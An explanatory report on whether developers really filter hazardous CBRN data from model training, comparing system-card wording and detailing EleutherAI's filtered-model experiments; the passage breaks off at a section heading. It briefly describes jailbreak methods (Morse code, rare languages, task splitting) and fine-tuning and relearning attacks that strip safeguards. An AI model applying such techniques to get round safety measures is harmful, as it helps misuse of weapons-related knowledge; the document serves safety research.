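# Developers' claims to have filtered dangerous data from closed AI models, and what outsiders can check

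## How dangerous material enters a model and how developers try to remove it

A large language model is a program that writes text and answers questions. Most of what it can tell a user about the world comes from the text its developer trained it on, which includes a large share of the public internet. Some of that text, such as pathogen research, toxic chemistry and accounts of past attacks, is relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developers of leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have said that they remove at least some harmful material before training. They often say so in a system card, which some companies call a model card, a document describing a model, its testing and its safeguards at release.

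*Hazardous-data filtering* means deleting documents, or parts of them, that contain dangerous knowledge before a model trains on them. Outsiders have trouble judging whether a developer has filtered well, because the companies keep their training data private and say little about the filtering. The research group EleutherAI complained in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that developers who reported filtering for safety did not describe their methods, how much they removed or the measured effect on the model.

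### How a model picks up knowledge

A language model picks up facts from the text it is trained on. During *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, the developer runs an enormous corpus through the model and makes it predict how each passage continues. After each wrong guess, the training software adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this process involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model that becomes good at predicting the next line of a chemistry paper also learns some chemistry.

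How well a model learns a particular fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured this in the openly published OLMo models. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of one), the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of correct recall, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Developers who filter data hope to make use of this relationship. No filter will remove common knowledge that millions of pages repeat, but a specialised laboratory technique may appear in so few documents that removing most of them makes a real difference. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind EleutherAI's post, suspect that this is why filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge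 than for diffuse habits such as toxic language.

*Post-training* follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves, such as how it follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines certain requests. According to Rathi and Radford (2026) in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, post-training mostly brings out abilities that the model already acquired in pretraining.

### Where a developer can act

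A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with a weapon can filter the data before pretraining, try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model afterward, and use post-training to teach it to refuse.

The familiar method is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The knowledge stays in the weights, so this protection works only while the model keeps refusing. Users get around refusals with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer anyway. Bengio and colleagues give examples that include writing the request in Morse code, writing it in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Anyone who can *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, can remove the refusals entirely. Companies that run models on their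 own servers can add separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, but these also leave the knowledge in the model.

*Unlearning* is any method that tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Its advantage is that it works on a finished model, but so far it has held up poorly under attack. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the observation that further training can rapidly undo it.

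Filtering acts earliest, and where it works, the model has no dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to bring out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art method for making models that stay benign when other people modify them. But the developer has to decide what counts as dangerous before a very expensive training run begins, and filtering out a topic that raises concern later means training again. Much of this knowledge is also *dual-use*, meaning that the same virology is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, so a filter aimed at attackers will also make the model somewhat less useful to researchers.

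### How a filter works

These corpora are far too large for people to read, so software has to sort them. Even the experimental corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used held about 410 million documents.

The filtering software that needs the least computing is a *keyword list*, which flags any document containing certain terms, such as the names of pathogens or laboratory methods. It takes almost no computing to run, but it cannot tell a weapons protocol from a newspaper article about a vaccine trial that uses the same words. A *trained classifier* is better at making this distinction. It is usually a small model, trained on examples labelled dangerous or harmless, that scores how dangerous each new document looks. Classifiers need more computing, which matters at this scale. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic,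 found that their most accurate classifier needed too much computing to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one. A developer can also combine the two methods by running the classifier only on documents the keyword list has flagged.

The developer picks a *threshold* and removes every document that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more of the dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Engineers measure this trade-off with *recall*, the share of the dangerous documents that the filter catches, and *precision*, the share of the removed documents that are dangerous.

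When dangerous documents are rare, a filter with a low false-alarm rate can still remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. As a hypothetical example, a corpus of 1 billion documents might contain 100,000 dangerous ones, or 1 in 10,000. A filter that catches 95% of them removes 95,000 and leaves 5,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it discards about 10 million of them, and under 1% of what it removes is dangerous. If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the filter discards only about 100,000 harmless documents and roughly half of what it removes is dangerous, but the 5,000 missed documents are still in the corpus.

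The developer in this illustration could truthfully announce that it had removed ten million documents, or that it had removed 95% of the dangerous ones. A reader could not work out from either figure whether the 5,000 dangerous documents that remain include the ones that matter.

Tests can also make a filter look more precise than it would be on ordinary web text. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built caught about 98% of the target documents in two test sets. Of the documents it flagged, 58% were targets in one set and 44% in the other. Their other reported figures imply that target documents made up more than a third of each test set. Such documents are presumably much rarer in ordinary web text, so the list's precision there is likely to be lower.

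Test documents can also mislead by not resembling real ones. Chen and colleagues had no labelled collection of dangerous documents, so they had a language model write one. The best classifier on this synthetic test was a large model given written instructions. But when they added it as a second stage in filtering real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about dangerous topics than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

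Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that keeps or drops whole documents has to lose good text or let bad text through. They cut individual tokens instead. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering is also hard because internet text comes in many languages and the harm in a passage can depend on its context.

### Four claims inside one sentence

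"We filtered dangerous material from the pretraining data" sounds like a single statement. Depending on how the reader takes it, it can amount to any of four:

- The *process claim*: the developer ran a filter as described.
- The *data claim*: the dangerous documents are absent from the training set.
- The *knowledge claim*: the model does not hold the dangerous knowledge.
- The *capability claim*: the model cannot give dangerous help, even with search tools or further training.

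Safety depends mostly on the capability claim, but developers can most easily vouch for the process claim. The inference from the process claim to the capability claim has a gap at every step.

A filter can run as described and still leave some of its target behind. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports a harmless example from OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers deliberately removed non-English web pages from the training data, but were surprised to find that the model could translate some French. They ran a language detector over the corpus and found about 10 megabytes of French still in it, and the paper prints examples of French phrases quoted inside English pages. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had filtered out non-English pages, but not that the corpus contained no French.

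The French text that filtering missed gave GPT-2 only a weak ability to translate. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations, it scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than swapping the words one by one using an automatically built dictionary. A false claim about what data was removed therefore doesn't necessarily make the claim about what the model knows false. That depends on how much of the data is left and what the model can do with it.

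Filtering can also remove a dangerous fact from the training data without keeping the model from learning it, because a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from hints. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities. No document said which city it was. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and the food people eat there. The researchers used the hidden city to represent a dangerous fact that a developer has censored but that still leaves traces, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

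The Paris experiment is an imperfect stand-in for filtering dangerous data, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and lacked only the link to the name. The researchers also found the ability to infer missing information unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complex structures. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, which weakens the case for relying on developers' filtering claims as models improve.

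A model without dangerous knowledge may still have dangerous capabilities, because it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biothreat-related research. With the question alone, the models did little better than guessing. With the abstract of the relevant paper in the prompt, they did nearly as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, and a model with a search tool would have similar access to such text. When the researchers combined the abstracts with fine-tuning on biothreat papers, none of the safeguards they tested held. They reasonably note that if a search can find the dangerous text, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little.

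### What an outsider can see

Which of the four claims an outsider can examine depends on what the developer hands over.

With a *closed model*, outsiders see only the responses from the developer's service, while the weights and training data stay private. Testing what the model will do gives them evidence about the capability claim, but they often have to guess why it fails. A model that gives no useful answer to a virology question may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge and refuse, or a screening program may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which allows more probing. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

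An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download. Outsiders can remove its refusals, train it further on the topic in question and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. These tests provide good evidence about a developer's claims regarding the model's knowledge and capabilities. Outsiders usually cannot check claims about the training data directly, because most developers who publish weights do not publish that data.

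A *fully open* model comes with weights, data and code, so an outsider can search the corpus for what the filter missed, or rerun the filter to see whether it behaves as described. Holding the corpus let OpenAI find the French in GPT-2's training data, whereas someone with only the model would have seen some clumsy translation and had to guess at the cause.

Developers of open models can also release *paired models*, two models trained the same way except that one is trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Any difference between them therefore comes from the filter. Someone testing a closed model has at most one model of such a pair. If it scores badly on dangerous biology, the filter may be the reason, or the model may just be weak at biology.

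One common test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its four-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that is related to weapons knowledge but short of it. A recent version has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology (*ICCU*, 2026), and blind guessing scores 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps a weapon requires.

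*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, as a more practical test that covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments on viruses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 172 of the test's 279 questions need images and that human experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions.

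## What developers have said about filtering

Developers describe their filtering mainly in system cards and launch posts. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies offering general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data. Statements about filtering are usually a sentence or two in a paragraph about where the data came from. They are more useful when the developer names the dangerous subject and the filtering method, reports how much data it removed and at what threshold, and compares the model with an unfiltered one.

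### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering in its section on data and training. OpenAI writes that it filtered the data through its processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". It does not say there whether the pipeline also removes material on weapons, biology, chemistry or anything else.

To meet the EU requirement, OpenAI also described the same data in a document dated one day before the system card. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and lists safety filtering among the steps OpenAI applies to public datasets before training. The system card does not mention safety filtering of Astra's data, and neither document explains what "safety" covers.

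The EU summary names some methods, but only for illegal content. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". (Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.) Because of the word "may", this would be true even if OpenAI had used only one of these methods. More importantly, most of the material that a hazardous-data filter targets is legal, such as published papers on how a virus spreads between mammals. A company could therefore remove every illegal document and leave all such papers in.

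The EU form has fields for copyright opt-outs and illegal content, but none for dangerous knowledge that is legal to publish. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional box at the end for other information about data processing.

OpenAI's summary gives more detail about where dangerous knowledge could come from. OpenAI lists academic, research and patent repositories, where much dual-use science appears, among the most relevant sites it crawled. It also trained Astra on synthetic text, some of it written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An older model that knows a laboratory method could write it into a newer model's training data, even if the developer had removed every web page describing it. OpenAI describes the whole text mixture as "filtered for quality and safety", so it may have screened the synthetic text too, but it does not say for what.

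Refusal training also limits what developers can claim about their data. To teach Astra to handle dangerous biology requests, OpenAI used examples built from threat scenarios that cover "a broad range of dangerous agents and high-risk workflows". These examples presumably pair a dangerous request with a safe reply, so they need not contain a usable protocol. Still, a developer that trains its model this way cannot truthfully say that its training data contain nothing about dangerous agents. It could claim at most that the data lack the operational details.

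OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which in its safety framework means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It does not claim that Astra lacks dangerous knowledge. For its public products, OpenAI says it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans", all of which act after the model has acquired the knowledge.

The published card does not describe a CBRN filter, but OpenAI may still have used one. The company describes its account of safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report.

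### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI used to be more specific about what it filtered and, loosely, how. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it used its Moderation API and safety classifiers to screen harmful material out of its datasets, including "CSAM, hateful content, violence, and CBRN". The Moderation API is a tool for flagging harmful text that OpenAI also offers to other companies. CSAM is child sexual abuse material, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI also played the filter down, calling pretraining filtering "an additional layer of defense" and saying that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

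A year later, OpenAI wrote in the data section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the same two tools "help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". The only example it gave was explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. It also mentioned "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks, without saying which risks. OpenAI no longer mentioned CBRN in this description, even though, as a precaution, it was treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry.

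In a preview card for GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI wrote that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive content, and it no longer mentioned the Moderation API in that sentence. A filter that removed only a tenth of the harmful documents would still "reduce" such content. In the Astra card's data section, only the reference to personal information remains.

OpenAI may have stopped filtering CBRN material from its main models, or it may have kept the filter and shortened the description. Its model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released two days before GPT-5, provides some evidence for the second explanation. OpenAI said there that it had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters, so the filters still existed and the company still thought them worth using. But filtering is more useful in an open-weight model, whose refusals anyone can remove, than in one that OpenAI runs on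 its own servers. The company could therefore have filtered the data for gpt-oss but not for GPT-5, and the GPT-5 wording fits either explanation.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. Classification can sort documents by language, quality, subject or danger, and Anthropic does not specify in that sentence which kind it used. Anthropic researchers have tested filters for hazardous data (Chen et al., 2025), but readers cannot tell from the sentence whether the company applied one to Fable.

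Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable to the public with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and gave Mythos only to vetted partners. Any filtering of the training data affected both models equally, so Fable's additional safeguards must be something other than filtering.

xAI's wording for Grok 4 (2025) is almost the same as Anthropic's. The company said in its model card that it filtered training data with methods such as deduplication and classification, for quality and safety. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. A reader who wants to know whether either company removed pathogen research learns nothing from these descriptions.

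### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta has gone further than other developers in claiming that filtering had an effect. In its launch post for Muse Spark, a closed model released in 2026, the company says pretraining data filtering is one reason for the model's strong refusals of dangerous requests.

Crediting a filter with refusals is odd, because models mostly learn to refuse in post-training. A model trained on little text about nerve agents would be more likely to give a vague or wrong answer than to decline. Filtering might still help indirectly, for example by leaving less dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to extract. Meta could show such an effect by comparing Muse Spark with a model trained on unfiltered data.

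Meta's longer account of the same model, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), gives filtering less prominence. Its summary of the measures that lowered the chemical and biological risk lists refusals, mechanisms to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of long-term behaviour, but not pretraining filtering.

Meta also reports that Muse Spark probably reached its "high risk" category for chemical and biological capability before the company applied safeguards. Because pretraining data is filtered before there is a model to assess, that rating already reflects any benefit from filtering, unless Meta assessed a separate model trained on unfiltered data, which its summary does not mention. If the rating does reflect filtering, then even with the filter Meta could not rule out that the model could contribute materially to the attacks it worries about.

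The refusal scores do not show how much the filter contributed. Muse Spark scored 98% on BioTIER, a set of biological refusal tests, compared with 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Meta ran these tests on the deployed system, so the score combines the model's own refusals with any screening around it.

### The statements compared

None of these statements includes the share of documents removed, the filtering threshold, or a comparison with an unfiltered model. The table lists the remaining points, starting with the newest models.

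| Model and document | What the developer says it filtered for | Method named | Claim made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, system card (2026) | Personal information | A "data processing pipeline" | Process |
| GPT-6 Astra, EU summary (2026) | Quality and safety; illegal content | Possible keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, for illegal content only | Process |
| GPT-5.6, preview card (2026) | Harmful or sensitive content | Safety classifiers | Process, with a weak data claim ("prevent or reduce") |
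| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, system card (2026) | Nothing specific | Deduplication and classification | Process |
| Muse Spark, launch post (2026) | Dangerous requests, as an effect on refusals | Pretraining data filtering | Process, plus a claim about behaviour |
| Gemini 3 Pro, model card (2025) | Safety and quality | Deduplication and unspecified filtering | Process |
| GPT-5, system card (2025) | Harmful or sensitive content; personal information | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Process, with a weak data claim ("help prevent") |
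| Grok 4, model card (2025) | Safety and quality | Deduplication and classification | Process |
| GPT-4o, system card (2024) | Child sexual abuse material, hate, violence and CBRN | Moderation API and safety classifiers | Process |

Only the GPT-4o statement lists CBRN material among the data the developer removed from training. No developer makes a claim about what its model knows. Meta's remark about refusals comes closest to a claim about what a model can do, but it covers only whether the model declines requests.

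In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that developers' statements about filtering lacked detail. The 2026 statements in the table also lack detail, and OpenAI's statements have become less precise since 2024.

Companies are also disclosing less about their models in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. xAI scored 14. These scores cover disclosure overall, so they are weak evidence about filtering. A company could also earn credit for describing how it removes harmful content without mentioning pathogens.

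### Why developers disclose so little

The best argument for secrecy is that a description of the filter could help an attacker. An attacker could use a keyword list of obscure agents and techniques much like a reading list, and the examples used to train a classifier might help even more. OpenAI makes this argument about other safety material. It withholds the details of the threat scenarios it used for Astra because they "may pose information hazards", although it showed them to selected third parties for feedback.

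This is a good reason to keep the list private, but a much weaker reason to withhold figures on how the filter performed. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that a company removed 0.5% of its documents, or that its filter caught 90% of a test set. O'Brien and colleagues published the recall and precision of their keyword list, and a frontier developer could do the same without revealing the keywords. It could also show the list to trusted reviewers, as OpenAI did with its threat scenarios.

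Commercial secrecy is another likely reason developers publish little detail about their filtering. Anthropic calls its training data a "proprietary mix", and companies treat the composition of their data as a competitive advantage. A detailed filtering report would reveal something about that composition, such as how much virology data a developer had collected. But a company could report the share it removed as a broad range, and rivals would learn very little from that. OpenAI already does this for the size of its text data, which the EU summary gives only as "more than 10 trillion tokens".

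The size of the data is a more practical difficulty. A developer may not know what remains in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which makes it hard to support claims about what the data contains. OpenAI, for example, was surprised to find French in GPT-2's training data. But this doesn't justify saying nothing about the filtering process, because software that deletes documents can also count how many it deletes.

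In the *Deep Ignorance* paper, Kyle O'Brien, Stella Biderman and their colleagues addressed this difficulty by filtering their own corpus and releasing the data and models for others to inspect. Commercial corpora are much larger, but the companies that build them also have far more money and computing power.

Developers may also have less flattering reasons for saying little about filtering. A company that expects little from its filter, as OpenAI seemed to in 2024, has little reason to describe it at length. Vague claims are also safer than precise ones. If OpenAI said that its filter removed 99% of documents on listed subjects, a former employee or a court could later show that the figure was wrong, but it would be very hard to show that a filter did not "help prevent or reduce" something.

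## The Deep Ignorance experiment, with its data and models released

None of the developers' statements about filtering includes a comparison between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made that comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained one language model on ordinary text and others on filtered copies of the same text, then released the models and the original data. They published the paper in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

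O'Brien and colleagues filtered out what they call *biothreat proxy knowledge*, the kind of biology that the WMDP test covers, which is harmless in itself. They explain in their blog post that this choice let them be fairly open about their data and results. A company that filters out real weapons knowledge could not be quite as open.

### Building the filter

The researchers started from 24,453 biology papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, pull out technical terms that rarely appear in general text. They then used the same model to discard terms with no clear link to biological risk, and kept only terms for which the labelled papers supplied at least 40% of the occurrences. That left 6,178 terms. (In an appendix they put the number of papers behind the list at 15,231, the portion they had set aside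 for building the filter.)

Deep Ignorance prints a random sample of 100 terms from its filter. The sample includes virus families such as filoviruses, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and the names of common laboratory kits. Because many of the terms belong to ordinary medicine, the filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two of the filter's terms. It flagged 8.42% of the main corpus, or about 34.5 million documents.

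For the second stage, the researchers made a classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Trained on the labelled papers alone, it would have learned to recognise dangerous biology only in scientific articles. The same facts might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added tens of thousands of web pages that Llama had labelled.

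The classifier read each flagged document in chunks and scored each chunk between 0 and 1. If any chunk scored above 0.0105, the researchers removed the whole document. They set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones.

Filtering all the data in both stages used 0.83% as much computing as training one model, not counting the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and needs very little computing. About half of the 0.83% went on generating example text with Llama, while running the classifier over the corpus used only about 0.25% as much computing as training. The researchers think the share might shrink further for larger models. The computing required is therefore a weak reason for a developer not to filter, at least if it uses a small classifier.

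### Training the models

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. The researchers trained each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion formed an *annealing* stage, a short final round of pretraining on more selective text. Half of that was fresh web text, and the other half included academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. The researchers included more scientific text than is usual at this stage so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP and filtering could make a difference.

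Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the researchers trained the filtered models on some documents twice to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. Everything else about the training was identical, so each filtered model can be compared directly with the baseline.

They concentrated on three models:

- The *baseline* trained on unfiltered data.
- The *strong filter* model trained on data from which the keyword list alone had removed every flagged document. That took out 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing.
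- The *weak filter* model had the same first stage as the strong one. In annealing, the researchers removed only flagged documents that the classifier also judged relevant, which came to 4.96%, and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

The names "weak" and "strong" are a little misleading, because the two filters removed exactly the same web pages for the first 500 billion tokens of training and differed only for the last 50 billion.

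### Stopping the models from guessing

A filtered model might score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing any of the biology. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer choices.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. Second, they built a *cloze* version, in which the model sees only the question and so cannot compare the options. They calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the four answers, adjusting for length, and counted the most likely one as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the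 above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

On the original test, the baseline scored 53% and the two filtered models scored 40% and 41%. Always choosing the longest answer scores above 40% with no knowledge of the subject, so a score of 40% isn't evidence that much dangerous knowledge survived filtering. A raw WMDP score from a closed model is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Filtered models might also score badly because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions from their training data, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers gave the baseline and the weak filter model extra training on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the shortened WMDP test, so the gap of roughly ten points between them remained.

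### What filtering did to the scores

The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard added after pretraining. It trains the model to scramble its internal processing on the forbidden topic and keep it normal otherwise. They also tested a version with *latent adversarial training*, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model against that too.

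The table gives percentages of correct answers, taken from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The "extra weak" filter used both stages with a classifier threshold of 0.5 and removed only 0.94% of documents in the first stage and 2.02% in annealing.

| Model | WMDP biology, shortcut questions removed | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU |
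|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Extra weak filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 |
| Strong filter with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 |

The strong filter brought the model down to guessing on the cloze test but not on the multiple-choice test. On the latter, the baseline scored 18 points above chance, and the weak and strong filter models still scored 9 and 10 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that their best filters bring WMDP scores to near chance, which fits the cloze results much better than the multiple-choice ones. The remaining multiple-choice points may reflect biology that the filter missed, or test-taking tricks that still worked after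 the shortcut questions were removed. The cloze results favour the second explanation, but the cloze test is hard for models this small. Even the baseline beat chance by only 11 points on it, so a little leftover knowledge might not show.

In its first stage, the extra weak filter removed about a ninth as many documents as the strong filter. It still achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in scores, averaged over the two WMDP tests. So if a developer reports only that it removed 1% or 8% of its data, readers cannot work out how much the model failed to learn.

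Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. On MMLU, the weak filter model scored almost the same as the baseline, and the strong filter model scored less than two points lower. On the average of MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense, the weak filter model did slightly better than the baseline, 57.9% against 56.1%. Most of that gain came from one reading test, LAMBADA, and is probably not a benefit of filtering, because the baseline's score on that test had dropped from 63% to 47% during annealing.

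The effect on harmless biology is less clear. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, but they plotted these scores in a chart without listing them in their tables, and they claim no apparent loss only for "non-bio capabilities". They also left virology and medical genetics out of the harmless-biology test because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. That was reasonable for measuring the filter's precision, but the test therefore omits the legitimate science that a virus filter is most likely to damage. Anyone can run the missing comparison, since the models are public.

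### What the filter threw away

The small loss is surprising given what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues print random examples of documents that the weak filter took out of the annealing data, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code. The filter also removed French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring, probably because the classifier was trained only on English text.

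The researchers concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. The results support this for models of this size on these tests. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much data might change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

Deep Ignorance does not measure how accurate the filter was on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. The 98% recall figure comes from test sets the researchers assembled themselves. For the real data, they inferred from the drop in the model's WMDP scores that the filter must have caught enough. So even in this unusually open study, the researchers cannot say how many relevant documents stayed in. They have good evidence about what the model knows, but only indirect evidence about what remained in its training data.

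### Training the knowledge back in

A *relearning test* trains a model further on the removed topic to see how quickly the knowledge returns. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the labelled WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, covering about 305 million tokens. They did this four times per model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small add-on. One such run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which a small group could easily manage.

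All the models improved, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the baseline to the end. The circuit-breaking models returned to the baseline's level after only a little training. According to the researchers, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the safeguards added after pretraining. They also say their attack was longer than any in ten earlier studies of models with at least a billion parameters; the longest run they found in those studies was 3,000 steps. They compared filtering only with circuit breaking and left out a rival method, TAR, which earlier work had found to be fragile, to need a lot of computation and to damage the model's general abilities.

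The attack was also a demanding test, because WMDP's creators wrote its questions from papers in that same collection. In an appendix to the conference paper, the researchers instead used the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had rated most relevant. Fine-tuning on these raised WMDP scores less than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The researchers expect that an attacker with everything the filter removed would do better than one with only those 80,000 documents.

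Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with no biology training, gave the clearest contrast between filtering and circuit breaking. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The circuit-broken models evidently still had the knowledge, and the safeguard had only made it hard to reach.

In the table, the circuit-breaking model appears to know less than either filtered model before any tampering. An outsider with only these test scores would have wrongly concluded that it was the model that lacked the knowledge. Fine-tuning exposed the difference, but outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer offers that service.

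O'Brien and colleagues are modest about how much protection this gives. They point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. But an attacker may lack good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous documents would probably take more expertise to assemble. In their blog post, they therefore claim "tamper-resistance" rather than the stronger "robustness". They expect filtering to hold up against people with little data but fail against someone with a large supply of good material.

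Besides filtering the data, the researchers tried teaching the model false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with facts that were subtly wrong in one version and absurdly wrong in another, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on the other tests. They suspect that the fake papers made the models more attuned to biology and better at exploiting the test format.

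### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering gave almost no protection when the researchers put the relevant paper's abstract in the prompt. Claude wrote the test questions, one from each of 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP collection. Its instructions were to write questions that an expert could answer unaided but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering against supplied text. Filtered models with circuit breaking gave poor answers even when the abstract contained the solution, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the information comes from. The researchers recommend combining it with filtering, which resists fine-tuning. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract still defeated the combination.

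The test was easy for the model. Every prompt contained the right passage, with no misleading or irrelevant text, and the model only had to choose among four answers. A model with a real search tool would have to find the passage first, and anyone building a weapon would need far more than one fact from one abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can use dangerous facts it is given, but not how much that would help an attacker.

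O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in this for closed models. A company could keep dual-use biology out of the weights and give only verified researchers access to a database of it. That would work only if the material were hard to find elsewhere.

### What the researchers released and what they held back

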